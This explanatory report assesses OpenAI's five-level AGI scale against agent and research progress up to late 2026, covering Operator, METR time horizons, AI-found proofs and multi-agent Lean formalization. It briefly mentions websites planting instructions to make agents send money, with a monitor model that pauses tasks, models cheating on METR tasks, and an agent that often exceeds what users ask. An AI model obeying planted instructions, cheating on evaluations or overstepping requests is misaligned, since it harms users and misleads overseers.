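OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, on January 23, 2025. In the last minute of the launch video, Altman linked it to the company's five-level scale, saying, "This is the beginning of our step into Agents Level 3 on our tiers." GoTranscript's *Introducing Operator* (2025) identifies speakers only by number, but a colleague thanks this one as "Sam," and Kowalski also attributes the claim to Altman in *OpenAI Unveils 'Operator'*.

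The claim was cautious, since a company can begin a step into a level and still be far from completing it. It was closer to Altman's first statement about o1 than to the "clearly" of DevDay. He had opened the video by describing agents as systems that do work for you independently, but he didn't specify a minimum length for that work. OpenAI's two written posts about Operator that day don't mention the levels.

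### How Operator works

Programs usually interact with a website through an application programming interface (API), a connection that the site's owner sets up for other software. To have a model buy groceries on Instacart, a developer would have needed an API with every function the job required, and most websites don't have such an API. Operator doesn't need one because it uses the same screen, mouse and keyboard controls as a person.

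OpenAI calls the underlying model Computer-Using Agent, or CUA. It combines GPT-4o's ability to interpret images with reasoning that OpenAI trained, like o1's, through reinforcement learning. As OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) explains, the model works in a loop:

1. It receives a screenshot, which joins the earlier screenshots and actions it can draw on.
2. It writes a chain of thought about what has happened so far and what to do next.
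3. It clicks, scrolls or types, and then receives a new screenshot.

A researcher replayed part of this loop during the launch. The screen showed Instacart's search results for eggs. The model planned to add organic eggs to the cart and clicked the "Add" button, and the next screenshot showed the eggs in the cart. The model needed that screenshot to check whether the click had worked. It then planned to look for spinach, clicked on the search bar and typed the word. The loop also lets the model respond to unexpected results. When the reservation site OpenTable defaulted to a location in Virginia, Operator changed it to San Francisco, the city the presenter had entered in his settings.

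The loop ends when the model decides that it has finished or needs the user. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), Operator should ask for approval before it submits an order or sends an email. It hands the browser over to the user for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. The user has to watch it work on email and financial sites, and it declines some tasks, such as banking transactions.

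Most of these rules guard against the model's own mistakes, such as buying the wrong item. A website can also cause trouble by including an instruction telling the agent to, for example, wire somebody $100. OpenAI trained CUA to ignore such instructions and added a second model that monitors the screen and can pause the task.

### Short errands and mixed results

In the launch demonstration, the presenter gave Operator a series of errands. He asked for a table for two at a San Francisco restaurant at 7:00. In about 50 seconds, Operator found nothing at that time, offered 7:45 and tried to book it, but by then the table was gone and it had to look again. It also filled a grocery cart from a picture of a shopping list, found basketball tickets, and started looking for a tennis court, a house cleaner and ten pizzas. The presenter logged in and paid for the tickets himself. After about 15 minutes,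 he said he thought he had done "all my errands for the week."

OpenAI published these success rates for CUA:

| Test | Setting | CUA | Previous best | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Full operating systems, such as Windows and Ubuntu | 38.1% | 22.0% | 72.4% |
| WebArena | Imitation shops, forums and similar websites | 58.1% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
| WebVoyager | Live websites, such as Amazon and Google Maps | 87.0% | 87.0% | Not given |

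CUA was therefore about half as successful as people on OSWorld and about three quarters as successful on WebArena. On the two web tests it matched or barely beat the best earlier agents, but those were specialized for browsing, while CUA relied only on the screen image. OpenAI described most WebVoyager tasks as relatively simple.

OpenAI also had Operator attempt a few everyday requests ten times each. It succeeded all ten times at making a grocery list in a to-do app and at building a Spotify playlist of popular songs from the 1990s. It found a suitable townhouse in Seattle only three times. It fulfilled a request for a London concert hall eight times when the prompt included the hours and a suggestion to check the site's filters, but only three times when the prompt left these out.

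Unreliability becomes a bigger problem as the errands add up. Suppose an assistant gets each errand right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent. Its chance of getting 10 in a row right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and for 20 it is about 12%.

Operator easily met the label for Level 3 in OpenAI's document, "systems that can take actions." It also fit much of what Altman told Tan in November 2024, since he allowed an agent to ask for help. But it fell far short of the fuller description that Quartz took from Bloomberg's article, in which Level 3 acts for a user over "several days." The presenter's week of errands doesn't meet that description, because the errands were separate jobs that each took minutes. METR makes the same distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since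 many people could do them in parallel. Operator also couldn't have filled in for someone on vacation, the use Toubia imagined, because it would have needed that person for every login and payment.

### From Operator to the models of 2026

Altman promised more agents within weeks and months. In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, which searches the web and writes a report on what it finds, and in May it released Codex, an agent that writes and tests code. On July 17 it merged Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent. In a notice added to Operator's launch post, OpenAI described the merger as a product change and told users where to find the new mode, but didn't mention a level.

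Computer use improved quickly after that. gentic.news, which tracks agents' scores, puts the human level on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, at about 72%. A mid-priced Anthropic model from February 2026 matched that level, and an OpenAI model from May scored 78.7%. These scores aren't exactly comparable with CUA's 38.1% because the benchmark was revised, but within about a year, agents had closed the gap with people that OpenAI acknowledged at Operator's launch, at least on this kind of task.

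In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In his announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Altman praised the models' intelligence and efficiency but conceded that OpenAI had more to do to make them "nice to work with." He did not mention levels, although these models were far more capable agents than the one he had placed at the beginning of Level 3.

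Mowshowitz found that Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, and that it often does more than the user asked for. Misunderstanding a request is a bigger problem for an agent than in a chat, because the agent can spend hours on the wrong job instead of giving one bad reply.

### How METR measures the length of a task

OSWorld and WebArena measure how often an agent succeeds, but most of their tasks take people only minutes. The best available evidence on longer work is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts.

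To estimate it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then has a model attempt each task six times, checks for runs in which the model cheated, and fits a curve to the results. On a logarithmic scale of task length, the curve has this form:

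p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a human needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1, so p is one half.

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If the first figure is rounded to an hour, the horizon doubled about 4.75 times in 20 months, or once every 4.2 months. METR's own figure is 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have grown to only about seven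 hours.

However, the two figures in this comparison come from different sets of tasks. The original set had 170 tasks, only 14 of which took people eight hours or more. In January 2026, METR expanded it to 228 tasks, 31 of which took that long. By May even these were too easy, and METR warned on its website that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from newer and harder tasks, so some of the apparent growth may be due to the change in tasks.

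The growth rate seems more trustworthy than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, so METR's method can understate them as well as overstate them.

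If the same factor of 2.3 applied to the 27-hour estimate, the true value could be from 12 to 62 hours. A work week falls within that range, and Faisal cites The Information as reporting that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about that long. Ranges this wide are normal for these estimates. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and reports that METR's staff call the measure extremely noisy.

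### Several days of human working time

The meaning of "several days" is unclear in Bloomberg's description, as Quartz retold it. It might mean work that would take a person several days. Twenty-seven hours is 3.4 eight-hour working days, which most people would call several. On this reading, if it is enough to succeed on half of the attempts at software tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reached Level 3 during 2026, more than a year after Operator's launch.

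It also depends on whose working time counts. The people METR times are new to each task, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, who may need far longer than someone who already knows the project. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites estimates that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. At that speed, a 27-hour task would take less than three hours. METR's figure is the right one for a company deciding whether to give a self-contained job to a contractor or an agent. The lower figure is more realistic for Toubia's vacationer, who wants a substitute in a job they know well.

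An agent with a long time horizon in software can't necessarily run errands for days. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of tasks, including computer use and self-driving. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

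METR's tasks also leave out some of what Altman described as Level 3. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of the ways its tasks differ from real work. None of the tasks involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Altman told Tan that agents would work together. Operator's users also have limited money and lose some of it on a wrong purchase, so OpenAI made Operator ask before it places an order.

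A model that can do a self-contained software job lasting three days has an ability that no model had in early 2025, when a one-hour job had about a 50% chance of success. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that it's hard to say what of substance we learn from the benchmark. But this is evidence about one important kind of agent, and Level 3 as Altman described it also includes agents that deal with other people and spend their money.

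### Several days of elapsed time

"Over several days" could also mean that the agent keeps working while several days pass. METR's figures can't settle whether an agent meets this standard because, as METR warns, a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can act on its own. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they look up fewer things and often write a program in one go. An agent that works four times as fast as a person would need less than seven hours for a task that takes a person 27 hours.

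Taken literally, this reading favors slow agents, even though slowness makes an agent worse. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that computer-use agents could need tens of minutes for tasks that take people a few minutes. Most of the delay came from the model's planning and reflection, and late steps could take three times as long as early ones. An agent like that might spend days on a job that a person would finish in one.

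Elapsed time makes more sense as a criterion for work that can't be hurried. Someone who organizes a conference has to wait for replies, remember who hasn't answered and notice when a speaker cancels. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides the nearest evidence, from agents doing research tasks inside the company. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but at only 35% of those that involved launching one. The figures don't show how many days an agent kept watch, though, and monitoring a training run doesn't involve dealing with people who may change their plans, as organizing a conference does.

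### Several days of reliable work

People who hand over several days of work normally expect it to be finished. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and doesn't measure reliability. METR also publishes horizons at an 80% success rate, which are much shorter. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% but four hours at 80%.

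That ratio of four corresponds to b = 1 in the formula for the curve. If it also held for a model with a 27-hour horizon, the model would complete a 24-hour task, or three working days, 53% of the time. Even on METR's tidy tasks, its horizon would be just under seven hours, less than a working day, at 80% success and about an hour and a half at 95%.

METR doesn't publish a time horizon for a 99% success rate. To measure one, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It reasonably expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the others, because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike.

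Trying again doesn't always help either. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user could rely on the model for the first group if they knew which tasks were in it, but they can't learn that from METR's overall rate.

Agents do considerably worse on real work. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. With a 27-hour horizon, the expected success rate on a six-hour task would be about 82%. Part of the difference may come from how OpenAI estimates human time, and part from instructions that make sense only to someone who knows the project.

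Using data from OpenAI and Google, Naam found that agents inside the companies complete 80% of tasks that are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. OpenAI's figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Three working days are 90 times as long as 16 minutes, or about 6.5 doublings. At METR's latest pace that would take roughly two years, but Naam found that the length of real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

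Agents have the most trouble when success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, METR rated the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar," up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it sets for employees.

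An unreliable agent can still be very useful to someone who checks its work. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. The researchers also supervise these agents closely. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct. A user who leaves an agent alone for several days can't catch those mistakes as they happen. If Level 3 requires agents that can be trusted to work alone for that long, OpenAI had not reached it by November 2026, nearly two years after Altman announced the first step.

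## Level 4: AI that makes discoveries

Altman has said publicly that o1 reached Level 2 and that Operator was a first step into Level 3. No OpenAI executive appears to have publicly claimed Level 4, although the company's models have settled several famous open problems in mathematics since September 2026. OpenAI has described Level 4 in more than one way, and whether the company has reached it depends on which description one uses.

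### Three criteria

The label in the July 2024 document is the loosest description, requiring only that AI "aid in invention." Altman's account to Tan is stricter because it requires the AI to produce new results itself, as a scientist does. He gave another criterion at DevDay in October 2024, in the recording published by Latent Space. After listing the levels, he said the leap beyond agents would be to "something that can really increase the rate of new scientific discovery," which he considered a very important part of AGI.

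A model can aid invention without producing new results, as an episode from October 2025 shows. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that Bloom had missed. This is useful to a mathematician, but the solutions weren't new, and the OpenAI researchers admitted their mistake.

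The rate of discovery is the hardest of the three to judge because it requires a comparison with how fast science would have moved without AI. A model could produce new results without changing the rate if experts spent as much time checking its work as they would have spent making their own discoveries.

### Forecasts and the research intern

At DevDay, Altman was less certain about the timing of this leap than about agents, though he expected it before long. He had once thought it would need new ideas, but the airfoil and similar demonstrations persuaded him that existing models could achieve much of it. Outsiders can't yet tell which view was right. The models behind the 2026 mathematical results were unreleased when OpenAI announced them, and Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that the company withheld the prompts and the computing time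 for each problem in its largest batch.

OpenAI began to set dates in 2025. In a livestream on October 28, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, set targets of an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, Harvey (2025) took the later target to mean a system that can handle entire research projects on its own.

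The company's other forecasts were more ambitious and harder to check. In January 2026 Weil predicted that the year would be for science what 2025 had been for software engineering (The Decoder, *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*). In July OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) suggested that AI could help compress decades of scientific progress into years.

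The first target was due in September 2026. On September 6, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

That definition is closer to aiding invention than to making discoveries, since a person still chooses the task and directs the work. In OpenAI's data from the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but OpenAI acknowledged that the agents still needed significant steering, especially on more complex tasks. The claim therefore holds only if "can carry out" allows for regular help from a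 person, as it might for an intern.

The target for March 2028 is much closer to Altman's version of Level 4. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. OpenAI's September post doesn't mention the five levels. But if the automated researcher is an innovator in Altman's sense, OpenAI's timetable puts Level 4 more than a year away, and even then only for AI research.

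### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

OpenAI released its mathematical results in three stages. On September 8 it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that a fluid's flow can start smooth and still break down in finite time. On October 6 the company released 722 manuscripts with 372 groups of results. On October 26, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced discoveries in computer science, mathematics and physics. The company called these manuscripts "raw research data" that experts would have to turn into scientific understanding.

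The computer science result concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true," and none involves more than three variables. The task is to find out whether some assignment of true and false to the variables meets all the conditions at once.

Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. Better algorithms multiply the exponent by some fraction, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this fraction can't get arbitrarily small. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that for some constant δ greater than zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(δn) steps on the hardest inputs. Researchers came to rely on the hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard, by showing that solving one of them quickly would also give a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

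In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disproved ETH with an algorithm that beats 2^(δn) for every δ, once n is large enough. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives this running time for Anthropic's version:

2^O(n × log log n / √(log n))

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks toward zero, but extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, it is 0.97 for a million variables and 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables. According to the same paper, algorithms of this type can't beat the best older ones on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. For comparison, the observable universe has around 2²⁶⁶ atoms. According to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*, OpenAI acknowledged that practical improvements would take significant further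 research.

OpenAI's model found an algorithm that also counts how many assignments work. The company then confirmed the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. Anthropic wrote in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that one of its models had found the core of the paper's algorithm without human input.

People contributed mainly before and after the proof. They had posed the problem and identified the barrier. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that a group led by Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams took on the job of checking and explaining OpenAI's work. Two of them had helped propose the hypothesis and are now explaining why it is false. OpenAI also left it to this group to credit the researchers whose ideas the model had drawn on, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics,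 computer science and physics*.

Other researchers quickly worked out what the speed-up means for related problems. Methods that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane published in 2001 extend it to many of them, such as finding the largest group of people in a network who are all strangers to one another. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) identifies several problems for which this doesn't seem to work, mostly because the solution has to form a connected network. The natural way to express connectedness in 3-SAT takes on the order of n log n variables instead of n, which cancels the gain.

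Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) looked for a replacement for ETH in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. They found that a weaker assumption, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, is still plausible and supports the usual way of proving that problems are hard. This assumption rules out algorithms that run in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero, and the new algorithms are much slower than that. Many of the old hardness results can therefore still hold in a weaker form.

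### Local smoothing and the Kakeya conjecture

The mathematical result is about waves. A wave can become very intense at one point for an instant, but this focusing averages out over time. The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, specifies how much smoother the average must be. On October 18, OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in any number of dimensions, and the company had a Lean version of the proof the next day.

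The proof also settled the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a region can be if it has room for a needle pointing in every direction. It is connected to Sogge's conjecture because mathematicians can break a wave into packets that travel along thin tubes. If tubes in many different directions could overlap in too small a region, the packets would pile up there, and the wave would focus more than Sogge's conjecture allows. Long before 2026, mathematicians had worked out this connection and a similar one to Stein's restriction conjecture, another central problem in the field. Because of this human work, the new proof solved three famous problems instead of one.

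Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* notes that people had proved the Kakeya conjecture in up to three dimensions. OpenAI's October 6 results included a solution in four dimensions, and 20 days later the company had one for every dimension. This time it released the manuscript directly for mathematicians to study, without appointing a group of experts. Mathematicians will also have to work out how much the proof relies on earlier methods.

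### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

Physicists describe three of the four fundamental forces with Yang–Mills theory, and its predictions match experiments extremely well. But nobody had shown that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. A standard approach is to replace space and time with a grid of points inside a box, where the theory is well defined, and then show that it stays well defined as the grid becomes finer and the box grows without limit.

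OpenAI's model wrote a proof for the pure theory, which has no quarks or other matter. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes the company's account that the model finished on September 9 and the Lean version was ready on October 16. The written proof is 1,147 pages, and the Lean version has about a million lines of code.

Five physicists, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, then checked that the theorem in the Lean code was the one OpenAI had announced, which a computer can't do. They declared themselves satisfied on November 10. They didn't go through the argument line by line, and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes their statement about the written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

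Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the model had constructed Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed. OpenAI had a related problem with Navier–Stokes. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI suggested that its models may have found two different proofs.

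The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the prize problem, told Mint that Balaban's program had no obvious obstacle but was very complicated, and that ten Balabans could have finished it by the 1990s. Quanta Magazine reports that the Navier–Stokes solution also relied heavily on earlier work, an unusual strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whom another mathematician called the heroes of the story.

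Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, objects that OpenAI oversold the result. Solving the prize problem requires showing that the theory exists and that it has a "mass gap," meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI's proof doesn't address the mass gap. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit argues that the proof doesn't complete the existence part either, because the problem's official text excludes proofs by compactness unless they also establish further properties of the theory. A compactness argument shows that some sequence of ever finer approximations approaches a limit, but not that every such sequence approaches the same limit, and it may reveal little about the limit's properties.

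Woit quotes the text correctly, and the objection is serious. But Arthur Jaffe, who wrote that text with Witten, is on the committee that judged the existence part solved. The dispute is more about the prize than about Level 4. The same text calls even a construction in a finite space a major breakthrough, and OpenAI's proof covers infinite space.

### Aid and new results

By late 2026, AI's help in research is easy to document. One example is *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026), a paper on a two-dimensional relative of the theory above. Its human authors had their main ideas by February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol proved seven lemmas and propositions in the final stages. The authors had also found conversations with ChatGPT about existing tools "extremely helpful" since 2025. Both this work and the airfoil are Level 4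 by the July 2024 label.

The results of September and October also meet the criterion of being new, at least in mathematics. They build on human work, as nearly all human proofs do. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined the key devices in OpenAI's October proofs and classified some as new and others as combinations of known ones. In the proof of the ionization conjecture, for example, the model found a new way to use blurred observations of where the electrons are. To show that fluids can perform any computation, it combined three existing ideas. The disproof of ETH is also hard to dismiss as repetition of what experts had written, since most of them had assumed the hypothesis was true.

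Altman's comparison with a scientist sets a higher standard, because it includes exploring something poorly understood. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems for the October 6 release, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Nearly all of the results came from a single agent given a single prompt, so the model did the mathematics without much help. But people had written the problems and decided they were worth solving, often decades ago. Chandra and colleagues had found current agents weak at this part of research.

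Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, made a similar point about Yang–Mills. In Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, he observed that the theory was known, a strategy existed and a computer could check the answer line by line. He argued that choosing the right physical principles for a theory of quantum gravity is a fundamentally different task. OpenAI's models have therefore solved a stated problem as a great mathematician would, but they haven't yet shown that they can do the rest of a scientist's job.

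### The rate of discovery

People and machines together are clearly proving important theorems at a higher rate than before. More long-standing problems were solved in October 2026 than in any earlier month, and the average result in the October 6 release took only about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

People's understanding hasn't kept up with AI's discoveries. At a meeting in London in late October, mathematicians complained that AI companies were flooding the field with papers that people could hardly read, which risked creating an illusion of progress. The Yang–Mills proof fits that description, but the disproof of ETH doesn't, because other researchers used it within about a month to find faster algorithms, new limits and a replacement hypothesis. AI has sped up discovery enormously if discovery only means knowing that a statement is true, but less if it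 also means that people know why, since that depends on how fast experts can read.

Research on AI itself is a better test of the rate, because the companies measure their own work. OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026 its agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of its human researchers. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Experiments per researcher had also reached a record, but so had OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with these figures, because the tasks that agents can't do will take up more of its researchers' time and slow down the rest of the work.

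Google DeepMind has more direct evidence. In October 2026, the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to extra computing power and organizational investment.

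Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, sounded more impressed a month later, in an interview published on November 29. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep progress steady. But AI that only keeps the rate of discovery steady doesn't meet Altman's criterion, which requires the rate to increase.

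METR's time horizons show progress speeding up across the industry, but the cause is unclear because AI companies also had far more computing power in 2026 than before. The evidence so far is consistent with a modest speed-up in AI research, but it is much weaker than the evidence from mathematics.

### From proofs to experiments

Mathematics is an unusually favorable field for AI. A model can try thousands of arguments without physical experiments, and the proof checker Lean can reject the bad ones within hours. A biologist with a promising hypothesis has to grow cells or treat animals and wait for the results. Witten doubted that the Yang–Mills proof would change how even physicists work, since they already trusted the theory.

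AI can already help biologists analyze data and propose explanations faster. In a recent project, OpenAI, the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research had thousands of agents analyze data from millions of mouse brain cells, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026). The agents compared the effects of disrupting different genes with published research and finished in 32 minutes. But the experimental data already existed, and the agents produced possible mechanisms for scientists to test.

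The work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain. Suppose a study takes 12 months, with four spent on reading, planning and analysis and eight on experiments. If AI eliminated those four months, the study would still take eight, so the laboratory could do at most 1.5 times as many studies. Medical treatments take even longer to develop. OpenAI has acknowledged that a good idea may need years of further work before patients or customers benefit from it.

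In OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a study of how more than 1,800 scientists use ChatGPT, 98% of those surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They may well be right, because the calculation above leaves out the time AI can save by suggesting experiments that are more likely to succeed. The mouse-brain project could provide some evidence that AI can do this if, when scientists test the mechanisms, a larger share turn out to be real than of those biologists would have picked themselves.

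## Level 5: AI that does the work of an organization

Level 5, which Altman called "slightly amorphous," could mean that many agents finish a project that would normally take an organization. It could also mean that AI runs a business with few or no staff, or that it replaces an existing organization, such as a bank or a hospital. The evidence is strong for large projects and much weaker for businesses, and nobody appears to have tried to replace a whole organization. Most of the evidence comes from companies other than OpenAI.

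### Large projects by teams of agents

The best examples are two projects in which agents rewrote famous proofs in Lean. Mathematicians leave out steps that a colleague can fill in, but Lean requires every step, so this work, called formalization, is enormous. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a community effort since 2024 to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. He had a five-year grant for the job, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

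In August 2026, dozens of agents running on an unreleased Anthropic model finished it in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, and the final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic reported that its first attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The company then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that one of its researchers, Tianyi Peng, had built with colleagues at Columbia University.

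Prove2Me keeps a map of the project that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. If a statement is too hard to prove, an agent can split it, and other agents can look up which unproved pieces are ready to work on. Each piece has its own files, so the agents can work in parallel without editing the same files.

Peng's mathematical input consisted of occasional instructions, such as to finish a particular theorem soon. But people had already made the larger decision of which theorem to prove, and the agents followed three mathematicians' simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof. Anthropic's staff, not the agents, solved the coordination problem.

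Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a second, larger project, in which the startup formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days. The project produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean and turned up 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed more than a minor correction.

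Axiom has described how it divided the work in a later project, which formalized the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebra and geometry. According to Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, staff imposed a partial hierarchy, and the agents found their own tasks and worked out which ones they could do in parallel. At first, one of Axiom's Lean experts had to teach the agents taste.

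By November 2026 Anthropic had repeated the Fermat project without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer it. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, made up of a lead and 999 helpers. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself. It told the lead to divide up the work but left the agents to decide how to organize themselves.

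According to *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, the lead set up tables in a shared database within 10 minutes for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. It then assigned 16 or 17 agents to each statement. After 27 minutes, the team had proved only three statements. The lead postponed 47 that helpers considered too hard for the time available and moved nearly all the agents to the remaining 10, which took about 70 minutes.

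The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's proof depends. One agent had estimated the chance of finishing it at below 1%. The lead eventually assigned about 750 helpers to it, and they broke it into 2,418 subtasks, in a tree up to 10 levels deep. By then, helpers were creating and claiming subtasks without waiting for instructions. The whole project took 28.7 hours.

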